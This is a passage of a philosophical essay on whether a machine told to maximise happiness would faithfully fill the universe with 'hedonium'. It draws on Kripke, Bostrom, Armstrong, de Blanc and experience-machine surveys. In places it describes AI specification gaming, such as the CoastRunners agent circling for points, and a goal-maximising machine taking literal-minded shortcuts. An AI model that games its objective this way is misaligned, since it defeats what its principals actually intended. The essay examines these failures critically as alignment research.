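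This test is good at removing objections that rest on false beliefs about hedonium, but less good at showing what the remaining objections mean. Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, notes that someone can have full information, choose effective means, and still pursue any end, including one that harms them. Anna and Ben could therefore learn every fact about hedonium and still disagree. If Clara's objection survives the test, we would learn that she cares about friendship now, but not whether she cared about it for its own sake when she gave the machine its goal.

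Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, have held that rationality also includes choosing worthwhile ends. Gabriel describes a person who spends their life counting blades of grass, at the expense of their health and relationships. On this view, that person is irrational even if they know exactly what they are doing. If this view is right, perfect reasoning might show whether bliss loops are worth wanting. But Gabriel points out that people who hold it rarely agree about which ends reason requires. Hedonists could say that reason requires us to pursue pleasure, and their critics could say that it requires us to pursue much more.

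Information can also change people's values instead of revealing them. Clara might accept any future without suffering after watching a thousand hours of footage of people dying in pain, but refuse to give up human life for any reason after a thousand hours of weddings and reunions. This could happen even if all the footage was genuine. Showing her both kinds would be fairer, but she can't hold all of it vividly in mind at once, so someone still has to decide on the order and emphasis.

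### Restating an aim or changing it

Perhaps Clara hears about hedonium and adds the condition that the happy beings must have friends. We then have to decide whether she is explaining what she always meant or asking for something new.

A misreading is sometimes easy to identify. In DeepMind's Lego example, requiring the red block to be the right way up restates the aim, because nobody who wanted a stack wanted an upside-down block. Soares considers a series of amendments to Hibbard's proposal for a machine that promotes expressions of happiness. If the machine would build cheap smiling robots, we can require real humans. If it would then drug the humans, we can ban drugs, and if it would then manipulate their pleasure centres directly, we can ban that too. Soares thinks this approach is hopeless, because after each amendment the machine looks for the nearest method that remains.

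The same amendment can restate one person's aim and change another's. Anna never wanted robots, drugs or electrodes, so she could say that all of these amendments restate her aim. Ben could say this only about the first. The robots are useless to a hedonist because they feel nothing, but a drug that produces more pleasure with no bad effects is what he asked for.

We can find out which it is for Clara by asking why she wants the condition. If she thinks lonely minds feel less pleasure, she is still a hedonist, and the condition is unnecessary as long as the machine calculates total pleasure correctly. If she isn't sure of her reason, we can repeat the test we used earlier for freedom and offer her more pleasure without friendship. If she refuses even when friendship would halve the total pleasure, she values friendship for its own sake.

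Next we need to know whether she already did so when she gave the machine its goal. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to be useful in practice, and suggests defining them as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. We can then ask people about choices they have made. Suppose Clara once turned down a job she would have enjoyed more. If she did so because a friend needed her nearby, and not because she expected to feel guilty, her condition may restate something that mattered to her all along.

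But pleasure and friendship usually go together, so it may be hard to tell from Clara's past choices which one she was choosing. People's memories of their own reasons are also unreliable, as we saw from the men who sincerely explained why they preferred a photograph they had rejected. It would help if Clara wrote down what she meant by happiness before anyone told her about hedonium.

Petersen raises the deeper problem that there may be no sharp line between discovering what you ultimately want and finding a better way to get something vaguer that you already wanted. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer warm company to money, we could say that he has acquired a new final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and has learned how to achieve it. Similarly, Clara might say that friendship is part of what happiness is, and that she is only filling in the details.

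The test therefore works best when the original specification was precise. If Clara had asked for the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, sacrificing pleasure for friendship would clearly change her aim, and so would counting pleasure only when it occurs within a life. If she had asked for happiness, it might be unclear whether either would change her aim.

### What defenders of the theory had already accepted

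Nobody had argued that going round in circles was the true purpose of boat racing before the CoastRunners agent started doing it. If respected sailors had defended that view for years, the designers would have found it harder to decide what had gone wrong.

People who took hedonism seriously, such as Shulman and Pearce, worked out that it leads to something like hedonium before any machine could build it. This is good evidence that hedonium follows from the theory, and that a machine wouldn't have to interpret the theory unusually literally to think of it.

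However, it is weaker evidence about what Clara meant. People often adopt the name of a theory without accepting everything it implies. Someone who calls herself a pacifist may find, when an army approaches her town, that she had never ruled out defending it. Similarly, Clara may have called herself a hedonist because she thinks suffering is terrible and people should enjoy themselves more.

The defenders are also a self-selected group, because hedonists who hear about hedonium and can't accept it may stop being hedonists. Those who remain will tend to find it acceptable. Suppose 100 people call themselves hedonists, and 70 would give up the theory after thinking about hedonium. If we speak only to the remaining 30, we will find that they all accept it, and we may wrongly conclude that the other 70 meant the same thing by "hedonism".

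### When the intention doesn't cover the case

All these tests assume that Clara's original intention either included or excluded hedonium, but it may have done neither. Gabriel mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are usually incomplete and filled in as people go along. Suppose a woman leaves "all my books" to her niece in her will and doesn't mention her audiobooks. If she never thought about the audiobooks, she may not have intended either to leave them to her niece or to withhold them.

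Conitzer gives a more extreme example, in which humans try to do what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A council decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, since they could then watch other colonies develop more quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such cases, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature.

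He then suggests that the council might give up and maximise the ants' total pleasure minus pain. As he says, this would reflect the council's ideas about what is good for ants more than anything the ants wanted. A machine that filled the gaps in Clara's intention with hedonism would be open to the same complaint, but so would one that filled them with friendship and variety, because it would also be choosing for her.

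Clara is in a better position than the ants because she can understand a description of hedonium and form an opinion about it in an afternoon. But that opinion may be new, so it doesn't show that she had already decided when she gave the machine its goal.

Our concepts can also fail to fit the world as we understand it better. Soares imagines training a machine to make diamond, measured by counting carbon atoms that are bonded to four others. If the machine later develops a better theory of physics that describes only protons, neutrons and electrons, it may conclude that there are no carbon atoms. We know what to tell it, because "carbon" was our name for a nucleus with six protons. Conitzer mentions a harder case, in which people care about what happens to ghosts and a machine discovers that there are none. Clara's idea of a happy person may fall somewhere between these cases. It clearly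 applies to people and not to rocks, but she may have no rule for whether it applies to a recording of one ecstatic minute.

### Kripke's problem about rules

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic then asks how you know that, when you used "plus" in the past, you meant addition. Perhaps you meant "quus", where

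x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, you should have said 5. All the sums you have done fit both rules. The sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way, so remembering an instruction you gave yourself, such as to count two heaps of marbles together, doesn't settle which rule you meant. Nor does the fact that you were always disposed to answer 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a mistake isn't part of what they mean.

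We can make up two similar rules for the happiness of a mind m:

H1(m) = the pleasure in m

H2(m) = the pleasure in m if m is not a recording, and 0 otherwise.

Clara has never called a recording happy, so her past use of the word fits both rules, even though H1 gives a galaxy of bliss loops an enormous score and H2 gives it zero. Gabriel describes an engineering version of the same difficulty, which the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. Any behaviour that a machine observes would be ideal under many different goals. A machine that had watched Clara all her life might still be unable to tell whether she was following H1 or H2.

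You can worry about this without being as sceptical as Kripke's sceptic. Hardly anyone can take quus seriously as an account of what they meant, but many sensible people think a bliss loop isn't a happy life. Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, suggested that we say someone means addition when their answers agree with those of their community. Nearly everyone says 68 + 57 is 125, so this works for addition, but it doesn't tell us what Clara meant by happiness, because her community disagrees about bliss loops.

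David Lewis had a different reply, which was that some properties are more natural than others, and that we mean the more natural one unless our use of a word rules it out. Addition is more natural than quaddition, so we mean addition by "plus". A hedonist could argue that H1 is similarly more natural than H2, and that Clara therefore meant pleasure wherever it occurs. This seems right about H2, which I made up for the purpose, but another alternative, the idea of a person whose life is going well, may be just as natural as the idea of pleasure, and it would exclude most bliss loops.

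If nothing settles what Clara meant, hedonium is neither a misreading of her intention nor a faithful consequence of it, and the machine should ask her. Soares recommends building machines that notice when their training data doesn't cover an important feature of an outcome and ask their operators about it. He admits that this is difficult. A machine might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and the operators might lose interest long before it asks whether happy beings need brains.

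Clara decides the question only when she answers it. If she says yes, the machine will be following her new instruction when it makes hedonium. If it goes ahead without asking, she can't say it violated her intentions, but she can still object that it made the most important decision in history for her.

A group can lack a settled intention even when each member has one. Suppose Anna, Ben and David own a machine together, and each ranks three futures.

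| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Human settlement | Empty galaxies | Hedonium |
| Ben | Hedonium | Human settlement | Empty galaxies |
| David | Empty galaxies | Hedonium | Human settlement |

David cares most about preventing suffering. His first choice is to leave the galaxies empty, but he prefers hedonium to human settlement because hedonium doesn't suffer. Two of the three people now prefer hedonium to human settlement, two prefer human settlement to empty galaxies, and two prefer empty galaxies to hedonium. Whichever future the machine creates, a majority would have preferred one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this voting paradox in the eighteenth century, and Gabriel lists his work among the obstacles to combining people's views. The question of what the group as a whole wanted may have no answer here, although Anna, Ben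 and David all know exactly what they want.

### Ideal advisers who disagree

When Clara's intention doesn't cover hedonium, we could ask what she would want if she knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly. Philosophers have used this idea to explain what is good for a person. The best-known version is Peter Railton's, from the 1980s. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated and milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, and this is why clear fluids are good for him.

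Railton asks what the informed person would want their ordinary self to want, rather than what they would want for themselves. The two can easily differ. If you knew every street in a city, you would have no use for a map, but you would want your ordinary self to carry one. Similarly, a Clara who knew what the greatest possible pleasure was like might long for it, but we would still need to ask her what the ordinary Clara should tell the machine to do.

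David Sobel argued in a 1994 paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, that there may be no single adviser of this kind. To compare different lives, the adviser has to know what each is like. Reading about them doesn't seem to be enough, since nobody can learn what ecstasy feels like from a report. But if she lives them one after another, each life will affect how she experiences the next. After a year of bliss she may find friendship dull, but if she has a long and happy marriage first, she may find the bliss empty. Ten experiences can come in more than three million orders, and we have no guarantee that they all lead to the same advice.

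Sobel also considers making the adviser forget each life before she begins the next, then giving her all the memories at the end. The order of the lives then has no effect, but she suddenly remembers many incompatible lives, including some in which she despised what she loved in others. It isn't obvious why Clara should defer to such an adviser.

Bliss loops are especially hard for an adviser to report on, because the mind in a loop doesn't remember earlier replays. If the adviser remembers the experience afterwards, she knows what one minute of it was like, but perhaps not what it is like to have nothing else. If she doesn't remember it, she has learned nothing she can tell Clara.

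One way to handle disagreement is to require unanimity. Hedonium would be faithful to Clara's informed reflection if every reasonable version of her adviser endorsed it, and a misreading if every one rejected it. Otherwise there would be no verdict. This is cautious, but a single eccentric adviser could prevent a verdict even if thousands of others agreed. We could let the majority decide instead, but then we would need a way to count the advisers. If 600 reject hedonium and 400 accept it, a programmer could reverse the result by adding 300 slightly different versions of an adviser who began with a year of bliss and accepts it.

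It may be better to let Clara choose how she reflects, since this would keep the verdict connected to the person who set the goal. She probably has views about which changes to her mind would count as learning and which as damage. She might trust ten years of conversation with hedonists and their critics, and distrust a week on a drug that makes everything seem profound. But Ben might trust the drug because he thinks nobody can judge pleasure properly without having felt a lot of it, and Clara might distrust it mainly because she suspects it would make her agree with him.

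## Whether the smallest pleasure-producing structure would feel pleasure

Anna, Ben and Clara have all assumed that their machines would produce real pleasure. But a machine built to make hedonium could produce something that felt nothing. Ben would then have sacrificed every person in the galaxy for machinery without feelings, so his machine would have failed by hedonism's own standard. Anna's would have failed too. Critics could not use such a case to refute hedonism, because hedonists don't have to approve of a universe without pleasure.

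People on every side of the hedonium debate have reason to ask how much a machine could remove from a happy mind before the happiness disappeared. The smallest structure that still produces pleasure, if there is one, is the minimal pleasure substrate.

### Four ways to make a happy mind cheaper

Bostrom lists several shortcuts that a machine with hedonism as its final goal might take. It would leave out any mental faculty not needed for pleasure, and use any trick that preserved pleasure as the machine defined it. Whether that definition is right depends partly on what makes anything conscious, and there are dozens of theories about that. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) reviewed 13 of the most influential in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, and these theories conflict on every shortcut Bostrom lists.

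The machine might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, without memory, perception, language or the ability to plan and control behaviour. According to recurrent processing theory, experience arises when signals between neurons flow back as well as forward, so reward circuits with such loops could be conscious on their own. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. A machine without those systems would have nothing to receive the reward signal. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state, so the machine would need whatever lets a mind represent its own pleasure.

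The second shortcut is to simulate minds coarsely, leaving out what happens inside individual neurons. Doerig and colleagues point out that Microsoft Word runs on quite different operating systems, though a user may notice no difference. If pleasure is like Word, the machine can ignore any detail that doesn't affect how the program works. Global workspace and higher-order theories are compatible with this view, because they define consciousness by what parts of a mind do for one another. But other theories tie consciousness to a particular kind of synapse or to quantum processes, which a coarse simulation might omit. The philosopher John Searle ties it to biology. If he is right, no ordinary computer program feels anything, and the machine might have to grow its hedonium from living cells.

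Third, the machine might replace commonly repeated computations with a lookup table of stored answers. An argument that Doerig and colleagues use for a different purpose shows what could go wrong. A feedforward network, in which signals travel in only one direction, can match the inputs and outputs of a network with feedback loops as closely as you like. Recurrent processing theory implies that only the network with loops is conscious. So does integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration among a system's parts. Surgeons could in principle replace part of a patient's visual cortex with a feedforward implant, and the patient would behave as before and report no change.

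Doerig and colleagues call this the unfolding argument and use it against both theories, since it seems no experiment could confirm them. This is a serious objection to a scientific theory, but it doesn't show that either theory is false. If one of them is true, a machine could remove all the pleasure from its hedonium without changing any output.

People who think only inputs and outputs determine whether a system has feelings will more readily accept that a lookup table could feel pleasure. But a bliss loop is an extreme case because it receives no new input. Every step in it repeats an earlier computation, so the machine could store the whole minute as a list of states and read through the list. Nothing would then be computing the ecstasy, just as no division happens when you replay a film of someone doing long division.

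Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that a computer runs a program only if its parts are disposed to respond correctly to their inputs, including inputs they never receive. He imagines a computer whose broken parts happen to give all the right outputs by luck, and says that it mimics the program without running it. A stored list that records a mind doesn't depend on luck, but its entries don't respond to one another either, so the list may also fail to run that mind.

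The last shortcut is to let many minds share most of their machinery. Suppose a mind needs 100 units of resources. Ten separate minds would need 1,000 units, but ten minds that shared 90 units and had 10 units each of their own would need only 190. But Bostrom argues that extra circuitry creates another experience only if it works independently and would have been conscious by itself. If 10 units are too few for that, the 190 units create only one mind, which would have needed just 100. According to integrated information theory, too, overlapping systems can't each be conscious.

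### Why a small error could cost everything

Bostrom warns that a small error in the philosophical account of pleasure, or in translating it into code, could be catastrophic. A definition could be right about 99 designs out of 100 and still lead the machine to waste all its resources building the hundredth. The machine would favor the designs that need the fewest resources, and a definition is most likely to be wrong about those because they leave out the most.

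A machine that took its uncertainty into account might do no better. Suppose it has 1,000,000 units of resources. It can build full minds, which need 100 units each and certainly feel pleasure, or stripped-down minds, which need 1 unit each. There is a 2% chance that the stripped-down minds each feel as much pleasure as a full mind, and a 98% chance that they feel nothing.

| What the machine builds | Number of minds | Chance that they feel pleasure | Expected number of happy minds |
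|---|---|---|---|
| Full minds | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Stripped-down minds | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |

A machine that maximises expected pleasure would choose the stripped-down minds, and the universe would then almost certainly contain no pleasure. It wouldn't hedge by building some of each, because stripped-down minds produce twice as much expected pleasure per unit of resources. A hedonist who finds this reckless has to give up maximising expected pleasure, or at least forbid the machine to act on such small probabilities.

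### Do identical copies add up?

Even a design that certainly felt pleasure might not be worth copying. In the argument for tiling, the hundred-thousandth bliss loop added as much pleasure as the first, which is right only if two identical runs contain two experiences. Bostrom calls this claim Duplication. Its denial, Unification, is the view that brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. If Unification is true, the 100,000 loops in the earlier example contain 8 units of pleasure instead of 800,000. Replaying a loop forever would still produce only one minute of bliss, because each replay would contain the same experience.

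Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If you copy a brain that is in agony, you seem to create more agony, and torturing someone doesn't become harmless because an exact copy of their brain state exists in another galaxy. He thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure, since every human experience already exists. That would make it pointless to build hedonium out of human experiences, and also to relieve anyone's pain.

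In a mailing-list post, Bruno (2008) calls this wishful thinking, since a view can have terrible consequences for ethics and still be true. He thinks ethics survives anyway because some histories are more common than others. Duplication also leaves a problem for hedonists if the universe is infinite. Adding a galaxy of hedonium to an infinite amount of pleasure leaves the total infinite, so they need some way to compare outcomes other than by their totals.

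Bostrom also argues against Unification without relying on ethics. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some unlucky astronomers will get 3.1 by mistake. We can trust our reading because, if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers get 2.7 than 3.1. But if Unification is true, all observers with exactly the same experience count as one. Experiences of reading 3.1 would then be as common as experiences of reading 2.7, so our measurement would not be evidence of the true temperature.

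The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap small matching parts between the brains until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you end up on the other side without ever seeming to cross the table. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. But a believer in Duplication can say that there were two matching experiences throughout, whichever one we call yours.

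Bostrom's case for Duplication seems stronger, though a machine could do fairly well even if Duplication is false. It would only have to vary the loops, perhaps by giving each a slightly different shade of blue, as it could under the earlier rule that discounted extra copies.

Duplication has its own odd consequence. Bostrom argues that if you slid a sheet of insulation down the middle of every copper wire in a conscious computer, and divided every other component the same way, you would have two computers and two experiences. His reason is that each half would now carry on by itself if something disturbed the other. Before, current could have flowed around an obstacle in one half by crossing into the other. Yet the insulation changes none of the actual signals. If he is right, you could keep increasing a machine's pleasure by slicing its wires until they were as thin as physics allows. Anyone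 who can't believe that adding insulation doubles the pleasure has some reason to doubt Duplication, or to doubt that running a program is enough to produce experience.

Bostrom even thinks that there can be a fraction of an experience. Suppose a computer's logic gates are slightly random, but on one run they all happen to give the right outputs. The computer has run the program if the gates are almost perfectly reliable, but not if they are completely random. He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability, so he suggests that its quantity falls gradually, and that a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind. There would be less of the experience, but it wouldn't feel any fainter, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches.

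A machine making hedonium might have to decide how reliable its logic gates should be. If less reliable gates used half the energy and produced 0.85 of the experience that reliable ones do, they would yield 1.7 times as much pleasure per joule. If they produced only 0.3 of it, they would yield 0.6 times as much. The machine couldn't find out which fraction was right by asking the minds, because their reports would be the same in both cases.

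### Napoleon and the meaning of happiness

Bostrom assumes for simplicity that a suitable program would have experiences if a powerful enough computer ran it. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that a program also needs the right relation to a world. He starts from Searle's claim that a system can't get meaning just by manipulating symbols, but disagrees with Searle about what is missing.

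Armstrong compares four processes that carry out the same thinking as Napoleon at Waterloo. One is the living Napoleon. Two others are artificial, but their symbols still correspond to things in a real or virtual world. The last is a Boltzmann brain, which forms when particles come together by chance and will almost certainly fall apart soon afterwards. Searle would separate the living Napoleon from the rest, because he thinks organic brains are special. Armstrong instead separates the Boltzmann brain, because its thoughts of battle correspond to nothing around it, while the other three can make predictions about their surroundings and find out whether they were right.

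He then considers a crude attempt at hedonium, a program that keeps a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeatedly prints that it is ultimately happy. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would seem to describe a universe of agony. Since a change in English can't turn joy into agony, the program must never have contained either.

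Real happiness would need much more. Suppose a happy mind thinks of its happiest memory. Armstrong wants the program to use memory so richly that, even if programmers renamed it "spatula", an outside observer would have to conclude that "spatula" meant memory. The program would need to form many memories, retrieve them and act on them. A pointer to a memory module somewhere else wouldn't be enough, because changing the module could change what the program meant.

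This makes copying difficult, because a copy of a happy state may not be happy. A mind can only expect to become happier if events could surprise it. In a loop that always runs the same way, an expectation is either right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong doubts that this is still an expectation. A mind might also be happy partly because it believes it could explore the space around it, and that belief is false if other copies occupy all the space.

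One reader replied that none of this rules out hedonium, and that at most it limits how densely a machine can pack pleasure into the universe. The reader added that the required complexity might be below the human level, since an animal could be just as happy as a person. Armstrong answered that if animal happiness is enough, it doesn't need a sophisticated agent. He thinks human-like happiness would require more than human-level complexity, because the machine would need both a mind and an environment rich enough to give its symbols meaning. He would probably not object to a universe of varied, active and extremely happy agents, but he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for it.

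Other readers defended the Boltzmann brain, arguing that it processes its apparent sense data correctly, much as a mathematician reasons correctly about perfect circles that exist nowhere. Another suggested filling the universe with human brains whose pleasure centres a machine stimulates constantly, which would presumably feel real pleasure while doing little else. Armstrong wondered whether these brains would still be human. He reasoned that if they never used their memories, a surgeon could remove those memories without changing anything, so perhaps the machine had already lobotomised them.

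The argument works well against the crude program, since calling a number "happiness" doesn't make anything happy. It is less convincing about a faithful copy of an ecstatic brain, because pleasure may not need to mean anything. A newborn enjoying milk doesn't seem to be making a claim about the world. If a Boltzmann brain were physically just like yours during a migraine, it would be hard to believe that its lack of surroundings kept it from being in pain. Armstrong's argument shows that thoughts such as "I expect to be happier tomorrow" need a world to be about, but to extend it to bliss, he would have to show that bliss depends on such thoughts.

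### Could two neurons be happy?

Armstrong thinks the smallest happy structure may be larger than a person, but several scientific theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that it could be tiny. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) claim in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that for each model they discuss, one can design a very small network that meets the model's conditions but that hardly anyone would call conscious.

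If feedback is enough for consciousness, two neurons that send signals to each other are conscious. If consciousness requires neurons to fire in synchrony, three are enough. Another theory requires neurons to compete until the network settles into a stable state, and Herzog and colleagues can meet its conditions with seven neurons. Some theories require a loop of perception and action, which a thermostat has, since it senses the temperature and switches the heater on or off.

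The obvious response is to add a further requirement. Cognition of the sort needed to find the square root of 2 doesn't seem to be enough, since a calculator is better at that than most people. Size doesn't seem to be enough either, since ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three. Complexity seems a more plausible requirement, but Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons, in three loosely connected groups, that meet one proposed measure of it. They don't deny that feedback and complexity matter, but they argue that these features may be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient.

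Theories of this kind are especially dangerous if a machine uses them to produce as much pleasure as possible from limited resources. A neuroscientist who believes that feedback produces consciousness will still study brains, so it may never matter that the theory also applies to two neurons. But the theory would give the machine a strong reason to build pairs of neurons. According to the Doerig review, the human brain has more than ten billion neurons, enough for five billion pairs. The pairs would produce more pleasure than the person if each felt more than one five-billionth as much. If they felt nothing, replacing the person with them would eliminate that person's pleasure and produce none.

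Some researchers accept that tiny systems are conscious. *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* proposes that what looks like one mind is really many, each belonging to a different neuron. But it is unclear how such small minds would combine. Herzog and colleagues ask whether connecting two three-neuron networks, each with its own experience, would produce one mind, leave two, or create several new ones. A hedonist needs an answer to count the pleasure. If every small network counts, a human brain may already contain billions of subjects besides the person, and nobody knows whether they feel pleasure.

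The objection relies on the intuition that two neurons aren't conscious, which nobody has proved. Hedonists who dismiss our dislike of hedonium as an unreliable intuition should be careful about trusting this one. Scientists also can't easily test it. Doerig and colleagues say that good experiments compare a conscious case with an unconscious one. For example, people sometimes see a briefly flashed arrow and sometimes miss it, though their brains process it either way. No such comparison is possible for two neurons, which couldn't report anything even if they were conscious.

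Vaguer theories avoid the objection but explain less. If a "higher-order thought" is just one part of a network representing another, a very small network can have one. If it is the kind of thought human brains have, the theory doesn't explain which other systems have such thoughts, which someone designing hedonium would need to know.

### Translating pleasure into physics

All these theories are about consciousness in general. A machine also has to decide which conscious states are pleasant, and our ordinary idea of pleasure may not be precise enough for that.

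When we call an animal pleased, we usually mean that an experience feels good to it and that it wants the experience to continue, pays attention to whatever is causing it, and learns to seek that out again. These features mostly occur together in animals, so we rarely have to ask which of them is the pleasure. But they can already occur separately, as when an addict craves a drug he no longer enjoys. A more exact neuroscience would separate them further, and a machine could then build structures that had only one of them. The machine would have to decide whether "pleasure" referred to the smallest thing that accompanies the good feeling or to the whole group.

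Soares's diamond-making machine had a similar problem when its new physics contained no carbon atoms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. In his example, an agent defines a room's temperature by the movement of atoms, then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

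de Blanc's proposal is to find a translation from the new model back to the old one and use it to carry over the agent's scores. In symbols, if U(o) is the score of old state o, a new state s gets the score

U'(s) = the sum of φ(o, s) × U(o) over all old states o

where φ(o, s) is the probability that s corresponds to o. A computer chooses φ, together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model predicts as nearly as possible what the other predicts about the results of actions and about what the agent will see.

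He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The computer's best translation matches the old right-hand end to the new one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

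The middle of the corridor is harder to translate. The same translation matches the third of the five new places about equally to the old second and third places. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second place, the new second place would score 1 and the new third place about 0.5. The new third place is roughly half of what the agent wanted, and the original goal didn't specify how much that was worth.

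A happy dog is like the end of the corridor, because it has every feature that we associate with pleasure and any sensible translation will count it as pleased. A reward circuit in a box is like the middle. De Blanc's method might give the circuit a score, but the method matches states by what they lead to and what the agent observes. If two structures behaved identically and only one felt anything, it would provide no basis for treating them differently. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

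Both ways of translating "pleasure" have precedents. When chemists discovered that water is H2O, people accepted that a single molecule is water, even though it isn't wet. Pleasure may similarly turn out to be one small pattern of activity. But physicists explained temperature as the average motion of many particles, and a single atom doesn't have a temperature in the ordinary sense. If pleasure is more like temperature, a machine that isolated its smallest ingredient wouldn't produce pleasure.

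Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends treating values much as scientists treat observations. A new theory of astronomy still has to explain why the Sun appears to rise, and by default a new account of what things are made of shouldn't change what we care about. This is good advice for someone who learns that a happy dog's pleasure is neurons firing, because they needn't stop caring about it. But the advice doesn't settle whether a reward circuit is another example of what we cared about.

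*Ontological crisis in humans* observes that we mostly keep our everyday model of the world and consult physics only when we need it, so we have never had to decide which movements of particles are pain or pleasure. A machine that builds minds from scratch has to make that decision.

Some philosophers, known as illusionists, think that consciousness as people usually imagine it doesn't exist. If they are right, it is even harder to translate a goal that refers to the inner feel of pleasure. Atoms turned out to be less fundamental than physicists had supposed, but a goal about atoms still referred to something real. If the inner feel of pleasure isn't real, a goal about it may be more like a goal about Conitzer's ghosts.

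### What a tested theory of valence would settle

Some researchers hope to discover exactly which physical or computational patterns make an experience pleasant or unpleasant, and by how much. A theory of valence that did this and passed demanding tests would settle much of this dispute. We would then know whether reward circuitry needs memory or perception to feel pleasure, and how much detail a simulation has to keep. We could also learn whether large minds produce pleasure more efficiently than small ones, and so whether hedonium would resemble a person. Even people who reject hedonism could use the theory to check a machine's plans, by estimating how much pleasure and suffering each plan would create.

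Researchers could test parts of such a theory on people. If patients who can't form new memories still enjoy their food, forming memories isn't essential to pleasure. But researchers couldn't test everything on Bostrom's list this way, because they can record an experience only if someone notices and communicates it, which takes attention, some memory and a way to respond. A circuit without these couldn't report any feeling, so researchers would have to extend the theory to it from cases where reports were possible, as physicists apply laws tested on Earth to the inside of a star.

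That could be reasonable if the theory were precise and had made many surprising predictions, but nobody has a theory of valence that good. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested any theory of valence on structures as simple as those a machine might mass-produce.

Even a theory that identified pleasure perfectly at each instant would leave open how to add the instants up. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as unsettled whether the length of an experience should be measured by a clock or by how long it feels to the subject. If a computer ran a one-minute bliss loop a thousand times faster than a brain, each replay would take 0.06 seconds. If felt time counts, each replay would still contain a minute of bliss, so faster computers would produce more pleasure per second. If clock time counts, running the loop faster would not increase the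 amount of pleasure per second.

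## What people say they value, and whether reflection would lead them to hedonism

A machine could solve all these problems, fill a galaxy with real pleasure, and still give the people who chose its goal something they never wanted. Most of them would probably be like Anna, who asked for happiness without thinking about hedonium. Researchers have asked many such people whether they would give up ordinary life for more pleasant experiences, and the answers help show what someone like Anna means when she asks for happiness.

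What people say they value can't show whether hedonism is true. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that most people value wealth, but this doesn't mean that those who don't are mistaken. A majority's preference supports a claim about value only if the best explanation for the preference is that the thing is good. Hedonists therefore look for other explanations, such as an irrational dislike of change. Finding one would weaken the case against hedonism, but it wouldn't show that people want hedonium.

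### Nozick's experience machine

Nearly all the experiments use a story from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), in which neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain to give you any experience you like. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

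In 1989 Nozick told the story again and removed some of the reasons for refusing. Friendly beings from another galaxy now offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others. You forget that you have plugged in, so you can enjoy your friends without knowing they are unreal. Nozick expected most people to refuse anyway, and took this as a strong reason to think that more matters to us than how our lives feel from the inside. Many philosophers came to regard the story as a decisive refutation of hedonism about well-being.

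Nozick was right that most people would refuse the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original story, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality.

Their reasons were less helpful to Nozick. About a third of those who chose reality had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Some mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which have nothing to do with whether the machine would be good for them. Weijers also thought that about 10% had let their imaginations influence them too much, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. That judgement seems unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

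### Would you leave a machine you were already in?

People who refuse to enter the experience machine because they value reality should also want to leave if they discover they are already inside. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could now stay or unplug.

When De Brigard asked people whether they would stay in an experience machine or leave for their real life, their answers depended on what that life was like. According to Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 87% preferred to stay when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they were really a millionaire in Monaco. In another version, De Brigard described neither life as better and emphasised that the real one would be nothing like the life they knew,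 and 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith later put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

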